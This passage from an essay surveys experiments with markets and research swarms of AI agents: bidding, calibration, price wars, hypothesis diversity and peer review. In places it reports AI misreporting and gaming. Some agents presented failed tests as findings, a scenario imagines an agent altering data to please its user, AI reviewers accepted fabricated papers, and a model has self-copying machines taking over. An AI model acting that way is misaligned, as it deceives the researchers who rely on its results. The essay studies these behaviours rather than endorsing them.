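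It would be easy to modify the system so that agents could see their balance and became more careful as it fell, but the two sides would disagree about whether this was a step towards concern. A functionalist could regard it as a first step, especially if the balance came to affect everything the agent did. An enactivist would answer that the agent still doesn't produce itself. Dreyfus could add that "you have $2 left" is one more stored fact, like R1's instruction to look after its battery.

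Such agents would not necessarily be more competent, and the little evidence available doesn't suggest that more danger helps. When Qi and colleagues multiplied the rent by ten on MATH, the average fell from 43.9% to 41.8%. They didn't report a version in which agents could see the danger and respond to it.

### Who pays at the end

In each of these systems the money enters at the end of the chain, and people decide what it rewards. Baum and Durdanovic rewarded copying a stack, while Qi and colleagues rewarded right answers and efficient chips. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest replacing the reward with "consumers" who bid for the states of the world they want, which could let a system learn from people who disagree. These consumers would be much like the shopper who wants peaches in Hayek's market, and the programs would be like the canner, who has a stake in the peaches but no desire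 to eat them.

The programs do set intermediate aims. Nobody told the cleaners to clear a bad stack, and the agents in the cloud task learned to run light checks before asking for a resource-intensive evaluation. But these aims survived because they led to the reward. If a finance agent noticed signs of fraud in a filing while looking up a sales figure, reporting them would earn nothing unless the fraud affected the answer. An agent that regularly made such reports would use up its turns, pay its rent and go bankrupt. The economy can find new ways to do what people pay for, but it removes agents that pursue anything else.

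### Natural selection

A defender of the argument from precedent might cite evolution. Natural selection produced eyes, wings and people without a goal or an overall plan. The Economy of Minds also has variation, inheritance and unequal survival, so selection might likewise produce competence among programs that care about nothing.

This kind of selection is closer to breeding than to natural selection. Qi and colleagues decide that right answers count and copy the richest agents, much as a dairy farmer decides that milk yield counts and keeps the calves of the best cows. In nature nobody decides what counts, and what helps an organism leave descendants changes as other organisms change. A cow also looks for grass and avoids dogs, whatever the farmer is selecting for, whereas an agent in the economy has nothing to do except what the reward favours.

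Organisms also do for themselves much of what the training program does for the agents. They feed, repair and reproduce themselves, and selection acts on the differences between them. Baum and Durdanovic came somewhat closer to this by letting some programs write others and earn a share of their profits. After a week, the machine with these author programs had done 30% to 50% better than a version that discarded their work and used random mutations. But the author programs used so much computing time that the machine did no better overall than the simpler one.

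Another difference, Baum and Durdanovic point out, is that nobody enforces property rights in an ecology. They discuss Tierra and Avida, two simulated worlds in which programs copy themselves and compete, and conclude that such systems evolve complex behaviour but don't give credit accurately. In their view, a machine has to enforce property rights, or its programs will find ways to profit that have nothing to do with the problem.

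But profiting without helping to solve the problem is a fault only if somebody has set a problem. A program that lived off a bug ruined the Hayek machine, while a tapeworm, which lives off food that another animal found, is a success by the only standard that applies in natural selection. Much of the variety in nature comes from organisms finding ways to live that nothing had set aside for them. The rules that keep Baum's programs working on the blocks also prevent this, so they make the economy useful to its designers but less open-ended than evolution.

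Evolution therefore supports the claim that competence needs no overall goal. It gives much less support to the claim that the parts need no concerns, because on the enactive account even a bacterium has concerns. Viruses are better evidence for this second claim. A virus has no metabolism, so on the enactive account nothing matters to it, yet viruses evolve to evade vaccines without anyone designing them to. But they do so only inside living cells, which copy them.

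## Markets among language-model agents

In the Economy of Minds, an outside program fixed each agent's bid and kept its accounts. Other researchers have let language-model agents forecast, bid and trade for themselves, so the agents have to supply what people normally bring to a price system. In Hayek's tin market, for example, the canner knows his own factory, bids according to what tin is worth to him, and stops buying when he would lose money.

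### What self-knowledge is worth

*MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) uses a simple model to show when a market assigns work better than a fixed rule. In the model, someone with a task can hire a cheap agent or a more capable, more expensive one. Suppose the task is worth $10. The cheap agent costs $1 to run and can do half of all tasks, while the expensive one costs $4 and can do 80%. Whether one agent can do a task has no bearing on whether the other can.

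| Rule | Tasks done | Average cost | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hire the cheap agent | 50% | $1.00 | $4.00 |
| Always hire the expensive agent | 80% | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Hire both every time | 90% | $5.00 | $4.00 |
| Take the lowest bid from agents that know whether they can do the task | 90% | $2.10 | $6.90 |

In the auction, the cheap agent takes every task it can do, the expensive one takes the remaining tasks that it can do, and nobody pays for an attempt at the 10% that neither can do. If the agents based their bids only on their average success rates, the cheap one would win every task and the value would fall back to $4. The whole gain of $2.90 depends on each agent identifying which tasks it can do.

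Fradkin and Krishnan tested six models for this knowledge. They used 93 real problems from open-source software projects, each with tests that determine whether a solution works. Before each attempt, the model estimated its chance of success and the number of tokens it would use. (Tokens are the chunks of text a model reads and writes, and operators pay for them.)

| Model | Average stated chance | Solved | Tokens predicted | Tokens used | Auctions won |
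|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 | 5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 | 29.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 | 21.6% |

The models did the work about equally well but gave very different estimates, and all of them underestimated token use. Only the two Claude models forecast better than someone who gave the average success rate for every task.

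Fradkin and Krishnan then calculated the lowest payment at which each model would expect to break even, given a $2 penalty for failure:

bid = (token cost + $2 × (1 − p)) / p

In each simulated auction, one model was offered a random payment between $0 and $1 and got the job if it bid less than that. With 10 cents of token costs, a model that states a 93% chance of success bids 26 cents, while one that states 63% bids $1.33, more than the maximum payment. So Gemini won most of its auctions and GPT-5.2 almost none, although they solved the same share of the tasks. On average, the six models earned 8.5 cents per task, compared with 32 cents for a bidder that knew exactly which tasks it could solve.

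Each model next received a summary of its past record, including its success rate, its usual over- or underconfidence and how far it had underestimated its token use. The average stated chance of success rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the true rate of 79.0%, but the gap to the perfectly informed bidder only shrank from 24 cents to 23. A model can learn from its past record how often it succeeds but little about which tasks it will fail, and in the two-agent example all the gain came from knowing which tasks an agent would fail.

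Later models have the same problem as these six. In *Blind Spots* (2026), which covers command-line tasks, every model overestimated its chances of success by 13 to 41 percentage points.

### A working market

Fradkin and Krishnan also ran a live market in which the six models bid for 50 of the tasks. A failed task went to a different model for a second try. The market solved 29 tasks, and GPT-5.2 working alone with the same tools solved 24. When they ran the market again, it solved 23, partly because Gemini's overconfident bids crowded out models better suited to the work. A single language model that assigned the tasks without bidding solved 27.

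Differences this small could easily be chance. Fradkin and Krishnan think the market's advantage in the first run came mostly from having several different models available, not from the bidding.

Krishnan suggests why the bids contain so little in a follow-up essay, Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek*. People have private lives and knowledge that they can't easily share, while copies of a model start out the same. The copies' knowledge diverges only as they accumulate different memories, tools and records of past work. If so, today's agents mostly know the same things and have little private knowledge of the kind Hayek's shipper has about a half-empty steamer.

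### Reading a price

Participants also have to use prices to learn what others know. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, ran 1,772 prediction markets. A share in such a market pays out if the answer to a question is yes, so its price works as a probability. Three agents traded in turn, and the answer depended on three facts, each equally likely to be true or false.

In the easiest version, each agent knew one fact, and the answer was yes if at least two of the facts were true. If the first agent's fact is true, it should move the price to 75%. The next agent can infer from the price that the first fact is true, and if its own fact is also true, it should move the price to 100%.

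In the hardest version, the answer was yes only if exactly two facts were true, and each agent knew all but one of them. All three were in fact true. The first agent sees two true facts and can't tell whether the third is true, so it should set the price at 50%, and the second should leave it there. The third agent can now work out the answer:

1. Suppose the fact it can't see were false. The second agent would then have seen one true fact and one false one.
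2. The second agent would also have known that the fact hidden from it was true. Otherwise the first agent would have seen two false facts and set the price at zero.
3. The second agent would therefore have been sure of a yes and moved the price to 100%. It didn't, so all three facts are true and the answer is no.

In the two easier versions, the typical market gave the right answer a probability close to 100%. The probability fell to 73% in the third version and 50% in the hardest, no better than chance. The hardest version is a disguised form of a well-known puzzle about coloured hats. The models could describe that puzzle when Galanis asked about it separately, but none seemed to recognise it in the market.

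Galanis ran another 576 markets in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better on the three easier versions but not on the hardest, where they more often left the price near 50% instead of being confidently wrong.

The average agent in the first markets lost £46 of the £1,000 it started with. People have similar trouble, so indifference to money is a poor explanation for the loss. Most people manage no more than two steps of reasoning about what others know, and Galanis cites a study in which prices in human markets reflected less than half of what traders privately knew.

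### Honest bids

In a first-price auction the winner pays what she bid, so a bidder can profit only by bidding less than the full value, which economists call shading. In *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026) study AI agents that bid this way for the right to answer users' requests. If one agent values a request at 10 cents and bids 6, while another values it at 7 and bids 6.5, the second agent wins and 3 cents of value are lost. They argue that competition should keep such losses down, because cheap models trained to imitate the best ones often perform nearly as well.

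Some auctions charge the winner the second-highest bid, which makes it safe to bid the full value. But in *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), the agents' most common plan in these auctions was still to bid just below their value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense when winners pay their own bid. An agent that values an item at $10 and bids $9 loses to a rival who bids $9.50, when a bid of $10 would have won the item for $9.50 and gained the agent 50 cents.

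Shading a bid only makes sense for a bidder that wants a profit. An agent with no interest in profit could report what a job is worth, and its designer can instruct it to, so having nothing at stake may be an advantage here.

Agents can also bid badly when they are told what an item is worth to them. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) gave small models a private value and the estimated chance of winning with each possible bid. Several chose badly, mainly because a token limit cut off their reasoning, and they recovered at least 99% of the loss when they had room to finish. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), language models traded in Vernon Smith's double auction. Their prices, like the random traders', stayed more scattered than people's in every round.

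### Selling below cost

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) describes a market whose agents seem to have nothing at stake. Five firms, each run by a language model, sold the same product for 365 simulated days. Each started with $500, paid $1 per unit of stock and $2 a day in overheads, and paid a daily tax of 5% on its cash. Customers compared the prices of a few firms and bought from the cheapest. When customers compared three prices, firms run by Gemini 3 Flash undercut one another until they were selling below cost, and 87% went bankrupt. Of the firms run by GPT-5.4, 67% went bankrupt.

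Human sellers with their own savings at risk also sell at a loss, to clear old stock or to drive out a competitor, so the firms that ruined themselves this way were not necessarily indifferent to bankruptcy. Driving out competitors would have been profitable here, since the surviving firms ended up charging more than three times the unit cost.

The stakes also don't easily explain the differences between models. None of the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt in the same market, and they settled on a price of about $1.94. There is no reason to think Sonnet had more at stake than Gemini.

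Karten and colleagues then told some firms to hold their price above cost whatever their competitors did. When all five Gemini firms had this instruction, bankruptcies fell to 7%. The instruction failed when customers could compare all five prices, and at least 65% of firms went bankrupt whichever model ran them. The rules of the simulation largely explain this. If every customer can find the cheapest firm, a firm that holds its price above the others sells nothing, and at the simulation's costs it runs out of money in about 51 days, even if it cares deeply about survival.

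Karten and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, with rewards for keeping the market healthy. The training raised firm survival from 21% to 87%, and prices settled near $2.

The researchers supplied the aversion to loss, as Gode and Sunder did for their random traders. But in both markets it was enough that the traders avoided losses, whether or not they minded them.

### Contracts at a dollar each

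*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) provides the best evidence for separating poor self-knowledge from indifference. The study offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A success paid $1, a failure cost $1, and the model could decline. After each contract, the model saw its results and running total, unlike the agents in the Economy of Minds, which never see their balance. The contracts were chosen so that a model could complete about half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

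The models did badly because they overestimated their chances. Given those estimates, they made roughly the choices that would maximise expected gain, whereas an agent indifferent to losses might accept contracts regardless of its chances.

Some models also learned from losses. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptances to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. Its stated confidence fell only a little, so it had become more cautious without getting much better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profits stayed near zero. Nobody paid real money, so the experiment shows that a running total can influence a model's behavior, but not that the model minded losing.

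By contrast, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you*, found that promising models tips or threatening them made no meaningful difference to their scores on difficult academic questions. But this is weak evidence that models are indifferent to incentives, because a tip wouldn't help most people solve a physics problem that was beyond them either.

Knowing when to decline may need its own training. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), the best of 17 leading models scored only 59.5% on a test of recognising when not to act, and this skill was only weakly related to general ability. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes one approach, in which a model that abstains earns a fraction of the reward for a right answer, set in advance between 0 and 0.8. If the fraction is 0.8 and a wrong answer earns nothing, the model should answer only when it is more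 than 80% likely to be right.

### Bids learned from results

Systems can correct or replace agents' introspective judgments of themselves. *Agora* (2026) corrects each agent's stated confidence before turning it into a bid. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the language models unchanged and gives each agent a small neural network that learns what to bid from the agent's profits and losses. As in Holland's bucket brigade, each agent buys the unfinished task from the previous one and sells it to the next.

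In one test, agents with access to different collections of documents competed to help answer questions. All of them ran on a cheap model.

| | Questions answered correctly | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model working alone | 48.4% | 0.035 cents |
| Market of agents using the cheap model | 73.4% | 0.102 cents |
| Stronger model working alone | 78.8% | 1.060 cents |

The market scored 25 points higher than the cheap model alone, which is 82% of the stronger model's 30.4-point gain, at about a tenth of the stronger model's cost. When the agents learned to bid by a different method, the market answered only 40% of questions correctly, worse than the cheap model alone.

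At every step, a separate language model also scored each agent's relevance to the question, and the bidding networks used those scores. Much of the sorting by relevance therefore happened centrally, before any agent bid.

Gemp and colleagues found that the market collapses without competition. They simulated a chain of translators in which going from French to English through Spanish cost 2 cents and going directly cost 50. With only one translator for each step, the sole buyer of the Spanish text had no reason to bid more than the minimum. The French-to-Spanish translator couldn't cover its costs and left, and the failure spread back along the chain. Adding slightly different competitors at each step restored the cheaper route. Exact copies wouldn't work because they would bid away all the profit, leaving their owners no reason to enter the market.

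### Who sets the task and the budget

| Study | Who or what supplied the task | Money | What agents could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fradkin and Krishnan, live market | Problems in public software, chosen by the researchers | 90 credits of value per task, with a penalty for failure | Their bids, which were compulsory |
| Galanis | A question written by the researcher | £1,000 each | Whether to buy, sell or wait, and what to tell the others in some markets |
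| Karten and colleagues, price war | One product, chosen by the researchers | $500 each | Price and stock |
| Barkan and colleagues | Programming exercises | $1 won or lost per contract | Whether to accept, and how to do the work |
| Gemp and colleagues | Questions and a reward set by the researchers | Learned bids, with real token prices as costs | Their bids, and how to do the work |

In all of these studies, people decided what was worth doing and how much it was worth. The agents could do the assigned work well or badly, but none could start selling a different product or suggest a more useful question. The experiments therefore test how well agents pursue the goals they are given, and could not show whether agents would find new ones.

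Agents outside the laboratory may get much looser instructions. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, give the example of telling an agent to make $1 million on a retail website in a few months, starting with $100,000. Such an agent would have to find its own products and customers, but someone else would still have set its goal.

Hadfield and Koh also consider agents that shop on people's behalf. No one can spell out all their preferences, so the agents will sometimes buy the wrong things. With many shoppers, unrelated mistakes largely cancel out. But if most agents favour the same marketplace, or a third party manipulates them all, prices stop reflecting what people want.

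In a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes, machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some machines are defective and copy themselves faster than the rest, and buyers can't reliably tell which ones they are. The defective machines take over, all economic activity goes into making more machines, and human consumption falls to zero.

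## Communities of AI agents doing research

In the market experiments, researchers told every agent what to sell or which question to answer. Scientists mostly find their own questions, and Polanyi thought this was why science could work without a director. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave large groups of AI agents more of that freedom. They named a topic or field, supplied no scientific ideas, and told the agents to make progress and not to stop.

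### Seven months of reading

Gusev and Bernal Neira used the standard coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic on one computer, with subscriptions costing $800 a month. Each run started with a description of the field, a collection of papers that the agents usually gathered themselves, and permission to install any software they needed. The agents started thousands of other agents in all. An agent with no memory of the work had to review every result.

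Within a few weeks, the agents had produced material for 45 papers in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, along with eight proposals for laboratory research on catalysts. Twenty-two of the papers were complete drafts, and the rest were notes or parts of a longer document. Most extend known results modestly, as most published papers do. A few go further, including one that gives a computer-checked proof disproving a conjecture published by three optimisation researchers.

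Gusev and Bernal Neira have read part of this output and found no major scientific error. They estimate that checking all of it would take one person more than seven months, at three working days per paper or proposal. They haven't compared the computer-checked statements with the claims in the drafts. A proof checker verifies that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement is the one the author intended.

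The agents caught some of their own mistakes. One project certified limits on how good any solution to an optimisation problem could be, and it first reported certificates for 269 of 289 test problems. Another agent discovered that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected. The agents repaired the program, withdrew the claim and reduced the count to 203 before any person had looked at the work. Scientists in Polanyi's account correct one another's work in much the same way, though nobody knows how many errors the reviewing agents missed.

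A correct result may not be valuable. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe an earlier project that screened 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and flagged 212 possible solutions. Reviewers graded 200 of these and found 63 correct and 13 meaningful.

### Problems that already mattered

The agents in the swarms decided which problems to work on, but they found those problems in papers they had collected, where people had already thought the questions worth writing down. In several runs the instructions also described a named researcher's interests, which the agents used to judge what was relevant. Dreyfus would have called these interests more facts to interpret. A language model can interpret them, but the interests still belong to the researcher.

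In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an employee with no mathematical training had asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for about 42% of the zeros, and the model raised the figure to more than 66%. A full proof, found with AI, followed in November.

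That proof is a far greater achievement than anything in the swarms' drafts, but mathematicians had already made the problem important. They had spent more than a century on it and proved many theorems that depend on it, and in 2000 it went onto a list of seven problems with million-dollar prizes. The employee could therefore give the model the problem by name. This doesn't make the solution less impressive, since most people who have worked on the hypothesis also inherited it from someone else. But a scientific community also has to come up with problems like Riemann's.

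Mathematicians also disagree with AI companies about what a solution is for. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It accepts that AI can solve major problems, but argues that solving them is only a proxy for understanding and that using them as a benchmark harms mathematics. A proof that nobody has understood still counts as a success on the benchmark. Gusev and Bernal Neira share the worry about rushed announcements but don't think that aiming AI at famous problems is itself harmful. They point out that anyone with access to the models can now do this, whether or not mathematicians approve.

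### Twelve models and three ideas

If agents are to find new problems, it matters whether they find different ones. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this, called the hypothesis hivemind. The researchers gave 102 recent papers, 50 on materials and 52 on biology, to twelve models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. Each model read each paper ten separate times and each time proposed one new hypothesis that went beyond it.

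Bisht and colleagues used another program to turn each hypothesis into a vector, so that they could measure how similar any two were. A similarity of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common. A second measure, the Vendi score, estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains. Ten identical hypotheses score 1, and ten completely unrelated ones score 10.

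| | Materials papers | Biology papers |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity, same model answering twice | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Similarity, models from different companies | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Similarity, hypotheses about different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Distinct ideas in ten answers from one model | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Distinct ideas in one answer from each of ten models | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Distinct ideas in ten answers about ten papers | 6.5 | 7.4 |

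Asking a different company's model was therefore only slightly better than asking the same model again. However, pairwise similarity and the Vendi score largely capture the same thing. In a set of ten, the Vendi score would be about 3.1 if every pair had a similarity of 0.72, and about 3.8 if every pair had a similarity of 0.64.

The experiment has some weaknesses as a test of originality. The instructions were for a single sentence based on a gap the paper had identified, and a paper may identify only two or three. Bisht and colleagues didn't give the task to scientists, so we don't know whether ten biologists would have done better. The similarity measure also depends on subject matter, not just ideas. "Adding sodium will speed up the reaction" and "adding sodium will slow down the reaction" would probably score as very similar, although the difference would matter a great deal to an experimenter.

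There is evidence of narrowing among human scientists too. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Qianyue Hao and others analyzed 41.3 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. But AI use was associated with a 4.6% fall in the range of topics that scientists studied as a group and 22% less engagement between scientists. The study can't easily separate the effects of AI from those of the kinds of fields that adopt it.

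Bisht and colleagues suggest that AI tools need plentiful data and a measurable target, so researchers drift toward questions that have both. Their example is the search for solid materials to replace the liquid in batteries. A program can propose materials that conduct ions well, but someone has to decide whether conductivity is what's holding batteries back. The obstacle might instead be manufacturing cost or how the material behaves where it touches the electrode, and both are harder to turn into a measurable target.

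### Choosing the next experiment

The best models now do better than experts at a smaller kind of choice. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Its benchmark measures the last two with eight open-ended tasks in AI research, such as choosing training data for a model, and gives each task a numerical score.

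The model under test decides which experiment to run, and a fixed coding agent carries it out and reports back. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. If an expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. These results are strong evidence against the idea that only someone with concerns can tell what is worth trying next, because Opus 5.5 had indefinitely many possible experiments to choose from and wasted less time on bad ones than people did.

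But it could always tell which results were better, because each experiment produced a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without one. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and $3,000 for each, and asked the papers' human authors to grade the results.

The agents did all the engineering without help, and the directions they proposed closely resembled the authors' own. But they tested their ideas on tiny or artificial datasets and presented the failures as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

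The agents' own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats, then finished with more than half of their money unspent. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents had little grasp of what the time and money limits meant, which would produce the same behaviour as a lack of concern. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.8, which is older than the leading models in TasteVal, and got similar failures from GPT-5.6 Sol. A newer model might well do better.

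Newer models still have trouble judging what matters in their results. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but that none of the six models tested met the standard for an employee on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

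Choices of research problem are even harder to grade, because people disagree about which are better. Researchers at Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE (no relation to TasteVal) from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. The designers looked for pairs on which people agreed, but they estimate that another researcher would agree with the benchmark's answers only 77% of the time.

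### One changed sentence

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, had an AI agent write its own list of questions, choose one, do the study and write the paper. A person supplied only a sentence or two about the research area. Fujimura revised these instructions over 13 development runs, and the questions changed with them.

| What the instructions said about the area | Candidate questions | The study the agent chose |
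|---|---|---|
| Computer science, with "problems of the AI era" welcome | 9 of 16 about AI or tools for AI agents | Errors in the editing tools of coding agents |
| Computer science, for readers who are AI research agents | 16 of 19 about AI behaviour or research practice | Whether AI agents check less when results support their hypothesis |
| Computer science, for researchers and practitioners | 11 of 15 about computer systems | Ranking documents in search results |
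| Any field, with a hint about societal problems and open data | 14 of 15 about societal problems | Monitoring chemicals called PFAS in drinking water |

Claude Opus 5.5 did the first two runs in the table and GPT-6.1 Sol did the last two. Other parts of the instructions changed as well, so this isn't a controlled experiment. But adding a sentence about societal problems was enough to move GPT-6.1 Sol from computer systems to drinking water.

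In another run, 7 of the 15 candidates were about compression, storage, caching or avoiding duplicate data. The instructions had tightly limited the agent's storage and computing time, and Fujimura suspects that the agent took its topics from its own working conditions. This is about as close as any of these agents came to studying a problem of its own. Fujimura treated it as a fault and told later agents to avoid it.

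Fujimura then held the instructions constant and reported all of the next five runs. In each, the agent wrote and revised a paper from scratch with no research advice from people. In one run, an AI reviewer noticed that scrambled data had produced effects as large as the real data, and the agent withdrew its main claim. So agents can formulate a question and answer it honestly, at least with a reviewer checking.

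The questions weren't very original, though. Two AI reviewers from other companies gave the papers average novelty scores of 3.0 and 2.2 out of 5, and in nearly all their reviews they judged the main answer partly predictable from how the agent set up the study. No agent could see the others' work, but all five considered using the same satellite dataset, and four used it. The last two both studied American wetlands with the same government inventory. Fujimura's procedure required a recent technology with public outputs and a way to check the answers, and few datasets qualify.

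### A shared record

In Polanyi's account, scientists can adjust to one another only because they can see one another's results and judge work in overlapping neighbourhoods. Most AI research systems give others little to judge. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the records needed to repeat a run. The same share reported any check that their results were new.

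In *Symposium*, Pratt (2026) proposes a system for keeping such records. Members of a Symposium community, mostly AI agents, publish data, analyses and arguments to a permanent history. Nobody can alter an entry, so members correct mistakes by adding new entries, and the originals stay visible. Authors must mark which parts of an entry are evidence, and later entries can cite only those parts as evidence.

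Authors must also state the purpose of every argument, including the decision it is meant to inform and the consequences of being wrong. A result that justifies a cheap follow-up experiment may be too weak to guide a patient's treatment. The software checks that authors have filled in these fields, and the members judge the quality of the science.

An agent can fill in the field about stakes without having any of its own, since the money belongs to the laboratory and the patient bears the risk. Dexter Pratt worries about agents that take on such stakes too readily. If an agent knows that its user's doctorate depends on a finding and discovers that the finding is weak, it might quietly alter the data to help. Taking on the user's stake would then make the agent a worse scientist, as concern for their own careers does to some people.

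Pratt uses invented records to show how the system works, so it is still unclear whether agents would do better science with it. The members' judgement is only useful if they don't all make the same mistakes. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which nine AI judges made the same mistakes so often that they were worth about two independent votes. For this reason, Gusev and Bernal Neira had the two companies' models check each other's work, though they expect this to reduce the problem rather than remove it.

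### Writing for the reviewer

Agents can also learn to please whoever judges them. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a field in which authors either write papers designed for acceptance or explore, and reviewers either check carefully or rely on quick signs of quality. People and AI systems can follow any of these strategies.

Suppose acceptance is worth 10 to an author. A paper designed for acceptance costs 1 to produce and an exploratory one costs 3.

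| | Chance with a careful reviewer | Chance with a quick reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Paper designed for acceptance | 20% | 60% |
| Exploratory paper | 50% | 30% |

If every reviewer is careful, an exploratory paper earns 10 × 0.5 − 3 = 2 on average, and a paper designed for acceptance earns 10 × 0.2 − 1 = 1. If a share y of the reviews are quick, the advantage of designing for acceptance is

−1 + 6y

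This is positive once more than a sixth of reviews are quick, so exploration can stop being worthwhile even when most reviews are careful.

Reviewers adapt to the papers they receive. Papers designed for acceptance take little effort to produce, so more of them arrive, and reading them all carefully takes more time. Suppose reviewers start to prefer quick reviews once more than half of the papers are of this kind. A field that starts with 30% of papers designed for acceptance and 10% of reviews done quickly will then drift back to exploration and careful reading. A field that starts at 60% and 30% will end up with no exploration. This can happen without anyone intending it, because researchers and reviewers are each following their own incentives.

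In Smaldino and McElreath's model, laboratories grew careless under a fixed publication standard. In this one, the standard also declines, because authors' habits change reviewers' habits. Temporary pay for careful reviewers could rescue the field permanently if it lasted long enough to pass the tipping point. Reviewers who read carefully even when it put them at a disadvantage would also help, so concern could matter in a way that the swarm experiments don't test.

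Liu and colleagues also use illustrative figures, so their model shows how a field could get stuck, not that any field has. They do cite evidence that AI reviewers are easy to please. In one study, AI review systems accepted up to 82% of papers that agents had fabricated without running any experiments, and some reviewers gave passing scores even after raising doubts about integrity. In another study, of 139 Austrian grant proposals, people tended to select the proposals they considered more novel, but the AI model GPT-4o did not. Newer models may be better reviewers, but authors will have them too, which could offset the improvement.

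### Why the ideas converge

Bisht and colleagues attribute much of the similarity in models' answers to preference training, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model toward the ones they like. They cite research showing that this training makes a model's answers less varied. That could easily explain why one model gives ten similar answers, but it explains the similarity between different companies' models only if all the companies' raters like the same things.

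The models also learned from much the same scientific literature, which leaves out most failed experiments and much of the practical knowledge of laboratories. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested proposed much the same directions as the researchers who wrote the papers. Those researchers had never had preference training but had presumably read much of the same literature. Bisht and colleagues mention an earlier machine-learning model that learned from unpublished failed experiments and chose conditions for making new crystals more successfully than experienced chemists did.

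A follower of Polanyi might say that AI models give similar answers because they lack concern. Scientists spread out across problems partly because different problems excite them. Models that nothing excites would all offer whatever seems most likely to be a good answer.

The evidence for this is weak. The scientists in Hao's study presumably cared about their work and still crowded together, as did the chemists who kept returning to familiar links between chemicals. In the example based on Kitcher's model, ambitious chemists who can't see what their colleagues are doing all choose the same method. The models in the hivemind experiment couldn't see one another's answers either, and nobody rewarded them for being different. People who cared a lot might also have converged under those conditions.

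An experiment could separate the explanations by giving the same papers and instructions to four groups:

1. ordinary models;
2. the same models before preference training, known as base models;
3. base models that have each learned from a different part of the scientific literature;
4. scientists who can't see one another's answers.

| Groups with more varied hypotheses than the ordinary models | Likeliest explanation for the convergence |
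|---|---|
| All three of the others | Preference training |
| Models with different literature, and scientists | Shared training data |
| Scientists only | Something else that scientists have, possibly concern |
| None | The task, because a paper leaves only a few obvious gaps |

Random sentences would be more varied than anything a scientist wrote, so experts who didn't know the source of each hypothesis would first have to discard the useless ones. Base models are bad at following instructions, so they would need examples to imitate. The third group would be the most expensive, because someone would have to train several models from scratch.

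Even then, the experiment could only point to concern by elimination, because nobody knows how to add concern to a model or remove it. A test on scientists would be more direct. Half of them could propose a hypothesis for a stranger to investigate, and the other half could propose one that they would spend the next two years investigating themselves. If concern leads people to different ideas, the second group's hypotheses should be more varied. But that group might all choose the same safe hypothesis, because two years is a long time to risk on an unusual one.
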